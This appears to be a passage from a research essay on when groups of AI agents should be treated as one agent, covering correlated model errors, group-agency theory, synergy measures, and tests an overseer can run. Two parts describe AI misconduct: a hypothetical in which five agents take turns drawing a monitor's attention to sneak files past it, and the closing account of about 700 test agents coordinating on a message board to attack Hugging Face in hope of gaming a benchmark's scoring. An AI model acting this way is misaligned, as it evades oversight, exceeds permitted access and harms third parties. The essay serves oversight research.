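Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. If that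 trend has continued, it will be hard to tell the best models of competing companies apart by their mistakes.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors can understate how often a whole group fails at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The mean error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate from all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 per cent.

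The size of the correlation depends on the task. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These studies measure different kinds of error, so the gap between their figures may have little to do with the models themselves. But if correlated error were enough to make a single agent, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would count as one, even though three rival companies make them.

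In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people at two universities each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Trouble with the same parts of a specification doesn't make the 27 programmers one agent, and it is no better evidence that the AI agents are one.

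### A common remedy without a common agent

Correlated failure may still be a good reason to treat agents alike. In the worked example, one failure raises the probability that the update is faulty from 0.2 to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.95. The company should then withdraw the update from every agent, including those that have not failed yet, because the next one has about an 86 per cent chance of failing. A carmaker recalls every car with a defective brake for the same reason, without supposing that the cars are working together.

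A remedy that covers all the decision-makers can also be fair to people whom no single decision would have harmed much. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from the study's set, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but others may have been rejected everywhere because of an error the models shared. No firm or model set out to exclude them, so there is no joint agent to blame, but correcting one firm's model would hardly help them.

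However, the remedy has to fit the cause. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods, and warns that a shared base model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding conventional algorithms. Changing models may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, because that rate also depends on how often each model is wrong on its own. In the update example, reducing the correlation from 0.53 to 0.40 would lower the joint failure rate only from 17 to about 14.5 per cent.

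Adding suppliers also does little to help when the problem is the information that all the agents read. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that misleading information made the agents in a simulated financial market fail together, and that using models from more providers would not remove the main source of the problem. It calls for audits of correlation across whole populations of models, just as financial regulators examine risks across banks as well as within each one.

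A vote can easily beat the average voter and still lose to the best one, so the following two results are compatible. Ron and colleagues compared a vote among three programs with an average program, and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a vote among 15 models with the best single model. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best model 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

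### Changing what one agent knows

An engineer can test whether the agents in the update example influence one another by interfering with them, but not by watching them. When the engineer sees agent 1 fail, the probability that agent 2 has failed rises to 65 per cent. But when the engineer makes agent 1 fail by disconnecting a tool that only agent 1 uses, agent 2's failure rate stays at 26 per cent. If that rate rose, agent 1's failure would have to be affecting agent 2.

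The same approach works with information, much like whispering a platform change to Ada. An overseer tells one agent something the others could not guess, such as that the client wants all prices in Norwegian kroner, and compares the other agents' work with runs in which nobody received the message. If the others also switch to kroner, the news has reached them and they have acted on it. The overseer may have to repeat the test with different agents. In Anthropic's Research system, for example, news given to one subagent might never reach the rest, while a change to the lead agent's plan could redirect them all.

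A response from the other agents does not prove that they share a goal, because they may only share an environment. If one agent learns of a sale and buys the last ticket, the others will change their plans, as any unrelated customer would. Competitors also react to news about each other, often faster than partners do. The overseer must also make sure that only one agent gets the message. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agents of the same kind can respond in the same way to common information. Editing a document they all read would therefore change everyone's behaviour at once.

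The lack of a response can also mislead, because copies that reason alike may coordinate without contact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models twelve open questions, such as one asking for any city in the world. They also ran the experiment with 301 people. In one condition, participants only had to give a valid answer. In another, they could earn a reward by matching another participant, and in a third, by differing from one. Each model answered each question 50 times per condition, with no shared memory. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

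| | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Ballestero and colleagues asked models for a positive number. The models answered 1 about 6 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, and 79 per cent of the time when they were rewarded for matching. Each worked out what the other was likely to say. Because a private message to one copy would not have affected the other, the test would have found no link between them, even though they were coordinating. To detect this kind of coordination, an overseer has to change the agents' incentives and see whether their choices converge, as this experiment did.

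The last column of the table also counts against treating the copies as one agent. A single agent that had to name two different cities would do so, but the copies named the same city more than a quarter of the time, even though they had good reason to differ.

Another approach is to look inside the agents. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measured how much each agent's internal state reveals about every other agent's, then looked for the split into groups whose states reveal the least about each other. In simulated games with teams they had set up, the method identified those teams and did not group agents that behaved alike without exchanging information. They caution that their measure cannot by itself distinguish direct influence from a common input. It also requires access to the agents' internal states, which an outside overseer usually lacks.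 Causal models state exactly how observing something differs from making it happen. Measures of synergy look for information that agents carry only jointly, which perfectly synchronised clones cannot provide, according to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.

### Groups whose members meet different fates

Members of a closely coordinated group may also meet very different fates. In professional cycling, teammates exhaust themselves sheltering their leader from the wind, and can finish half an hour behind when the leader wins. The leader's finishing time is then closer to those of the other teams' leaders than to those of the teammates.

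Suppose that five agents want to get files past a monitor that shuts down any agent it catches. On each attempt one of them takes the risky route and draws the monitor's attention, and the other four get through. The company restarts the agent that was caught, and the five take turns. Each agent fails on a fifth of the attempts, but no two ever fail on the same one, so the correlation between any two is

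$$\rho = \frac{0 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = -0.25$$

Begin and colleagues found a correlation of +0.40 between different models that were answering questions on their own. Those models would look more like a unit than the five agents do if judged by common fate, so an overseer who relied on that criterion would make a splitting error. The intervention test does better here. If the overseer privately tells one agent that the monitor will be off for an hour and the other four change their routes, the five are plainly connected.

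A group can also arrange for one member to take the blame. If one agent signs every risky action in the log, the company will probably suspend that agent and leave the rest running. The loss may mean little to the group if its members don't care which of them survives, like the twins who are happy as long as either gets what she wants.

An agent's sacrifice does not prove a shared goal. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that value the success of others for its own sake from those that help for instrumental reasons, and observes that commentary on recent incidents has often failed to separate the two. An agent may give way because it was instructed to or because it expects something in return, and either reason might explain why the OpenAI agents gave up their own runs in July 2026.

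People do not seem to need uniform behaviour to see a group as a unit. In the first study of *Uniform and Complementary Social Interaction*, groups whose members acted in complementary ways scored 5.05 for entitativity and groups whose members acted alike scored 5.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. Different roles are not the same as different fates, but people who can see a unit when members divide the work might also see one when some members are sacrificed for the rest.

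A defender of Campbell could reply that the five agents do share a fate if we record whether the files got through instead of which agent the monitor shut down. The cyclists also share the victory, and often the prize money. This is a fair reply, but the observer must know what the group is trying to do before choosing which outcome to record. An overseer who had only a list of shutdowns would see five agents whose fates looked unusually unrelated.

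## Tests that look for shared goals and control

If an overseer has to know a group's goal before judging whether its members share a fate, the overseer could look for that goal directly. Philosophers have studied when a group has beliefs and aims of its own. More recently, computer scientists have tested whether a group behaves like one rational decision-maker and whether its members jointly carry information that none carries alone.

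### Groups with beliefs and aims

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave three conditions for being an agent in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to both companies and AI. An intentional agent has:

- *representational states*, which encode how things are (its beliefs);
- *motivational states*, which encode how it would like things to be (its goals or desires);
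- *a capacity to act* on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company can meet the same conditions if its forecasts serve as beliefs, its targets serve as desires, and its staff act on them.

The conditions are not hard to meet. *Instrumental Robots* argues that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably has states that represent the board and the moves that lead to victory. Most AI agents that use tools would meet the conditions too. A group meets them only if the beliefs and goals belong to the group itself, which is harder to show.

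List argues that if we can't make sense of what a group does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as we believe in gravity because we can't do our best physics without it. He thinks some groups pass this test. Economists, for example, explain firms as profit-maximisers, and theorists of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. People who happen to be on the same street fail the test. So do workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even if they share intentions, because we can explain what happens by looking at the individuals.

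By this standard, a strict hierarchy of AI agents may be a weaker candidate for group agency than a loose team. In Anthropic's Research system, the lead agent makes the decisions, so we can explain most of what the system does as the lead agent using subagents as tools. An overseer would still be dealing with one actor, but that actor would be the lead agent rather than the group.

### The majority-voting puzzle

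Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, look after a company's files. They may delete the old files only if the owner has given permission ($p$) and the backup is complete ($q$). They vote on each question:

| | Permission ($p$) | Backup complete ($q$) | Delete ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept $p$, accept $q$, and reject "$p$ and $q$" even when each agent is consistent. If three agents each judge $p$ and $q$ independently, with even odds, this happens in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. In a very large group of such agents, it happens about a quarter of the time.

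An engineer who asks the three why the old files are still there will get no sensible answer, since the majority accepts everything that deletion requires. Evidence won't reliably change their decision either. If the engineer convinces C that the owner did give permission, the group's view of $p$ stays the same, because the majority already accepted it, but the vote on deletion switches to yes. The group's decisions don't follow from its beliefs, so no one can hold it to a view. Whoever decides whether the three vote on the requirements or on deletion itself can therefore determine what happens to the files.

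Inconsistency matters because beliefs and intentions depend on one another. In an example from *Legislative Intent and Agency*, someone who intends to eat cake must also believe that eating it is possible and prefer eating it to not eating it. Shea makes the related claim in *Representation and Agency* that if we explain an AI system's behaviour by real internal representations, we should require some unity of purpose.

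The three agents could get a consistent view in several ways, each with a drawback. They could vote on $p$ and $q$ and let the results decide whether to delete the files, but then they would delete them although B and C both think they shouldn't. They could vote only on deletion, but then they would have no reasons that anyone can check. They could let earlier votes bind later ones, but then the result would depend on the order. If they accept $p$ and reject deletion first, they must reject $q$, which most of them accept. Or they could let A decide everything, but then the view would be only A's. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments if it treats all members alike and all propositions alike, and settles each proposition by the votes on it.

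An investigator can look for these procedures. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) recounts the philosopher Peter French's 1979 argument that a corporation is an agent because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisational chart and rules that turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision. A chart alone can mislead, as it did in the home-network story, but the rules show how a group gets from its members' judgments to an action.

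Consistency is weaker evidence when the agents are copies of one model. If each of three copies is consistent and they always agree, the group will be consistent too, even if they have never been in contact and have no procedure for forming a common view. To find out whether they can keep a common view, an overseer would have to give them different evidence and see whether they reconcile it.

### Whether group agents are real

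*Groups as fictional agents* describes a more sceptical position, on which a group's beliefs and desires are a useful fiction and talk about them reports the attitudes of its members. Pettit accepts this for some cases, such as talk about what the bond market or the electorate wants. The position fits the file-keepers less well. If they vote on the premises, they are committed to deletion although two of the three reject it, so their collective view on deletion can't simply be a summary of the members' views on it. A sceptic can answer that the members at least accepted the procedure.

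The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, a critic of Peter French, objected that only individual people have real intentions, because only they have conscious minds to hold them. According to Fourie's summary, he allowed that we may talk as if groups had intentions. His objection could matter a great deal for moral blame, but it doesn't help anyone count AI agents. Unless AI agents are conscious, it implies that neither single agents nor groups of them have real intentions. An overseer who only needs to predict what a group will do can still treat it as if it had intentions.

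Enactivists, who tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves, are even stricter and require an agent to set its own boundaries instead of having an observer draw them. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros (2025) applied the enactivist conditions to current large language models and concluded that they are not agents. If that is right, no group of these models is a group of agents in the enactivist sense, but people still have to decide how many of them to switch off together.

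### Predicting a group as one decision-maker

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact definition of a collective agent based on how well we can predict the group, setting aside what goes on inside it. A simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the members, must faithfully predict what the group does. The members don't need a leader, as a jazz ensemble shows, or even the same goals.

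Their models include both what happens and the rules that produce it. The rule behind a decision $S$ is a *policy*, $\tilde s$. The *context*, $\tilde c$, consists of all the other rules, including those that determine what each action leads to. A *rationality relation* $\mathcal{R}$ specifies which policies count as rational in each context for something with a utility function $U$, which scores how good each outcome is. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best response, meaning the policies with the highest expected utility given everything else:

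$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde c) = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s,\,\tilde c}\,[U]$$

Let $F(\tilde c)$ be the policy that the decision-maker actually follows in context $\tilde c$. It is an agent, relative to $\mathcal{R}$ and $U$, if

$$F(\tilde c) \in \mathcal{R}(\tilde c) \quad \text{for every } \tilde c$$

An obvious objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function. A stone that lies still is maximising a function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, and reply that such a description makes no false predictions but no useful ones either. They therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, even when it observes the same things:

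$$P_{\tilde c}(S \mid \mathrm{Pa}_S) \neq P_{\tilde c'}(S \mid \mathrm{Pa}_S) \quad \text{for some } \tilde c,\ \tilde c'$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_S$ is what the decision-maker observes. A simple thermostat turns on the heater whenever the room is cold. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on. Its policy doesn't depend on the context, so it doesn't count as a non-trivial agent. A person who wanted to be warm would learn to leave the heater off.

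This condition answers only part of the objection. If every outcome has the same score, every policy is a best response, so anything whose policy changes with the context, for whatever reason, still counts as a non-trivial agent. The better safeguard is to choose a utility function first and then test whether it predicts what happens in new situations.

The remaining definition, *abstraction*, states when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Let $M$ be the detailed model, with outcomes $V$, and $M^*$ the simple one, with outcomes $V^*$. A translation $\tau$ turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and another, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention $\tilde y$ that $\omega$ covers,

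$$P_{M;\,\tilde y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

If we change something in the detailed model and summarise the result, we must get the same answer as if we had translated the change and made it in the simple model. If several results are possible, both models must allow the same ones.

### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to actor-critic systems, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. The actor chooses an action. The action affects the state of the world, which affects the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither directly tries to get the reward.

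Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. The most accurate prediction is

$$q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

Suppose $s_0 = 0.3$, $s_1 = 0.6$, $r_0 = 0.2$ and $r_1 = 0.9$. The critic predicts a reward of 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an engineer swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly predicts the actor's choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it does so for any values of these probabilities.

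An engineer who examined the parts separately would make a splitting error here. A standard method for finding incentives in single-agent systems suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence the state, yet together they steer it towards whichever state is rewarded.

The single-agent model has no critic, so it doesn't cover interference with the critic. If the engineer froze the critic's original predictions and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, so it would be wrong to treat the pair as a reward-maximiser. A group may therefore count as one agent under some interventions but not others.

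### A shared goal that falls short

The test also shows why a shared goal is not enough to make two agents count as one. Suppose two agents each store data in either an old or a new format, and both want the highest total score. They score 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if the formats differ. When both use the old format, neither can improve the score by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick the new format. Because the two agents can end up with a result that the single agent never would, Jørgensen and colleagues do not count them as one under best-response rationality.

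The two agents would count as one if each chose as though the other would adapt to its choice. Each would then pick the new format and expect the other to follow. Whether they count as one therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens to see whether the test can measure degrees of collective agency. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighs the benefits of their country's pollution against the harm from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into countries' preferences,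 and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur if the citizens' preferences hadn't changed.

| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, payments give citizens a reason to state their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. This makes the country exactly an agent by construction, so the result mainly confirms that the procedure works. The result for the median vote is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that median voting would make a country behave like a single agent with preferences of this form. Median voting also avoids the file-keepers' problem, because citizens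 vote on one number rather than several connected questions.

Under the random dictator method, one citizen drawn at random sets the country's policy. Treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the changes. Part of that failure is due to chance, because no model could predict whom the draw would pick. An overseer can't tell from a poor score whether a group has no goal or pursues one erratically.

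Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. If none of the members ever changes its policy in response to the context, as with a group of ten thermostats, the group won't either, provided that the simple model can represent everything the members observe without merging different observations. They suggest that results like this could help show that two AI models in a debate aren't secretly colluding, but they haven't yet tested the idea on language models. Their framework also describes only agents with stable policies, not agents that are still adjusting to one another.

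### Information that no single agent carries

Another approach is to look for statistical signs that agents complement one another. Suppose that two agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and a light comes on if the bits differ. Either bit alone tells us nothing about the light, but the two together settle the matter. Information that is available only from the agents jointly is called *synergy*. If both agents had read the same thermometer, either could tell us the temperature, and that information would be *redundant*. Information that only one agent has is *unique*. For two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, the total is

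$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Here $I$ is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a fair yes-or-no question.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used synergy to test when AI agents are more than a collection. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden number. They couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

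Agents that all reason alike do badly at this game. If the hidden number is 123 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120. If they all then guess 13, the total is 130. They will alternate between too low and too high until some of them behave differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents got only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. Others also got a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The rest got a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them. One of these agents reasoned that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, its own 8 would cover the lower part.

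Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the pattern of guesses did. Agents with personas differed more from one another in lasting ways, and those told to think about the others differed most. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about the others. Riedl describes this as turning a collection of individuals into a collective.

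The results were mixed on whether thinking about the others produced more synergy. A third agent's guess added almost no information beyond the best pair's, so the predictability came from pairs of agents aligning with each other. A separate test found synergy between pairs in 37 per cent of the groups given only the rules, 44 per cent of those with personas and 18 per cent of those told to think about the others. In one stricter analysis, which subtracted the behaviour of agents that simply halve the range, only the groups told to think about the others showed synergy. A simpler correction in the same analysis found none in those groups and clear signs of it in the rest.

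Another of Riedl's tests compared how well the group's total error and the individual guesses each predict the group's future total error. Joint tests across all the groups were highly significant, but only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually, at a threshold where about 5 per cent would pass by chance. The evidence for synergy is therefore much stronger for the whole set of groups than for any one of them, which is a problem for an overseer who has only one group to judge.

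Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense for the guessing game, where the agents have to aim at the same total while making different contributions to it.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly failed. With three of the four models, groups told to think about the other agents succeeded less often than groups with personas alone. Among the more capable models, Qwen3 had the largest drop, from 71 to 58 per cent. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

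### What synergy leaves open

The instructions gave every agent in the experiment the same goal. The conditions differed only in coordination, and no measure of synergy could have revealed the goal. Synergy doesn't even require a common goal. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If both choose at random, we can't tell who won from either coin alone, but we can from the two together, so there is a full bit of synergy even though the players' aims are completely opposed.

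Riedl and Rosas defend using synergy to test claims that a system is more than the sum of its parts, but they note that the theory doesn't specify what the parts are, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look, or how to measure redundancy. Their own example shows how much the choice of redundancy measure can matter. Two fair coins determine an outcome that happens only if both land heads. Together, the coins carry 0.811 bits of information about the outcome, and the method in their example counts 0.311 of those bits as synergy. A common alternative takes redundancy to be the smaller of the amounts that the two coins carry separately. Each coin carries 0.311 bits on its own, so redundancy is 0.311 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy for the same coins.

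A negative score on the comparison between a group and its members is inconclusive. The calculation subtracts what each member predicts, so information they share is subtracted once for each member who has it. If ten agents each predict a one-bit group signal perfectly, and the signal predicts itself perfectly, the score is $1 - 10 = -9$, however closely the agents are working together. A pattern in behaviour also doesn't establish what produced it, so an overseer who finds synergy in a log would still have to intervene to find the cause.

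### What each test needs and how it can fail

| | What an overseer must observe | What it misses | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's criteria | Likeness, access, pattern, and what happens to each agent over time | Agents that look different or take turns at failing | Copies of one model; a fault that affects everyone |
| Group beliefs and goals | Judgments on connected questions, and the procedure behind decisions | Coordination without any common view | Copies that always agree; one agent writing a tidy account for the rest |
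| One-agent model | Responses to deliberate changes | Erratic goals; agents still adjusting to one another | A translation flexible enough to fit anything; agents that recognise a test |
| Synergy | Long records of what every agent did | Close coordination that is mostly redundant | Shared feedback; short records; rivals whose choices jointly decide the outcome |

Campbell's criteria take the least work to apply, but they do worst when the members of a group deliberately behave differently, like the five agents that take turns drawing a monitor's attention. An overseer could model those five as one agent trying to get files out and predict how they would respond to changes. If the overseer moved the monitor to another route, the agents should change their routes. If the overseer stopped restarting the agents it caught, they should become more reluctant to lose one. If both predictions held,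 and the agents didn't respond the same way when kept apart, the overseer would have much better evidence of a common goal than any resemblance could give.

The one-agent model is probably the most useful of these tests for oversight, because it predicts what a group will do next. It is also the most demanding, since the overseer needs a plausible goal to test, permission to interfere, and enough trials to rule out a chance fit. The overseer won't get many trials with a group that has just started breaking into a network.

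All of these tests also need a list of members to start from. Fifteen agents can form 32,752 different groups of two or more, and no overseer could test them all. Campbell's criteria can help an overseer choose which groups to test first, such as agents that share a private folder, even if they can't settle whether a group counts as one agent.

The list may also be too long. If we add an idle agent to a group that really does act as one, a one-agent model can ignore it and predict just as well. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, offers a way to exclude such bystanders. In this logic, a group brings something about when its members successfully help one another to do it, and every member must give or receive help. Agent $i$ helps agent $j$ to achieve $\varphi$ if

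$$E_i(A_j\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \wedge A_j\varphi$$

In Troquard's logic, agent $i$ helps agent $j$ achieve $\varphi$ when $j$ tries to achieve it and $i$ makes sure that $\varphi$ will happen if $j$ tries. When three people lift a piano, each helps the other two. Troquard designed the logic so that a group's responsibility does not automatically pass to smaller groups within it or larger groups that contain it. If several agents broke into a network, an agent that made sure their attempt succeeded would belong to the group that did it, but an agent that only read their messages would not.

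## The OpenAI agents of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and no human told them to attack. The agents left tens of thousands of messages and long records of their reasoning, which makes the incident an unusually good real case for testing Campbell's criteria.

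Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

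The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, to search them. They warn that these search agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### From separate runs to a message board

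The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI found no model had ever solved. On 7 July the company began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test. Most of the relevant agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents at work, and it posted a request for help where they might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent, which came to call itself PHASEONE10841, did not realise that its request had started the messaging. It reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were "a collective".

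By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had the same goal, to find a way to get a passing score on a task they couldn't solve. Some hoped to find information on Hugging Face about how OpenAI scored the test. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then on the board had joined the attack.

### Rules, roles and sacrifices

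The agents soon developed rules for working together. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to say that a plan should not go ahead. Some shared files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. In one team, the owner, B, stopped responding, and its file disappeared. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

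The rules did not always work well. One agent said it would carry out a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident. On 13 July some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

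About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. (OpenAI removed the last part of the name before publication.) The agent had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a dossier of findings so it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] then gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

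Some of this work required experiments that could end the run of any agent that tried them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they should not have. One, KAM1196A, agreed to run an experiment, thinking "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would help hundreds and asked it to honour its commitment, and it seems to have gone ahead. Agent 49903 had proposed a kind of risky experiment that several others carried out, but when its own turn came, it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit and withdrew.

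A few agents refused on ethical grounds. One judged that the activity against Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out. Another considered emailing a real person to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had asked obeyed. Such scruples rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

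### Five candidates for the unit

An investigator could treat any of at least five things as the unit. The table applies Campbell's four criteria to each.

| Candidate | Similarity | Proximity | Common fate | Pregnance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent in the test (tens of thousands) | Strong: one test, few models | Weak: most never used the board | Partial: OpenAI could stop them all | None: separate runs by design |
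| Users of the board (about 1,200) | Strong, though on two models | Strong: one shared board | Mixed: many stopped at once, some gave up their runs | Loose: shifting teams and roles |
| Attackers (about 700) | Strong: about 95% on one model | Strong: one shared board | Mixed, for the same reasons | Clearer: "lanes" with coordinators |
| PHASEONE[big] (one agent) | Nothing to compare | One context | One run | Nothing to arrange |
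| OpenAI (staff and agents) | Weak | Strong on paper: it held the records | Partial: shared consequences | Strong: a company structure |

All four criteria fit the 700 attackers to some degree, but that doesn't establish a boundary around them, because similarity fits a far larger group just as well. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents in the test, but "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so at most 6 per cent of them used the board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from September 2026, describes another group of OpenAI agents, thought to be separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, so the two groups were alike without sharing an organisation.

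Being in the same situation was a better predictor of which agents would coordinate than just being in the same test. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. A task from that set was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside it. But a group made up of every agent with an unsolved task is also too broad. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,400 agents had an unsolved one, more than three times as many as ever used the board. A strict test of similarity would also leave out some real members, since about a tenth of the board users in the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the research model.

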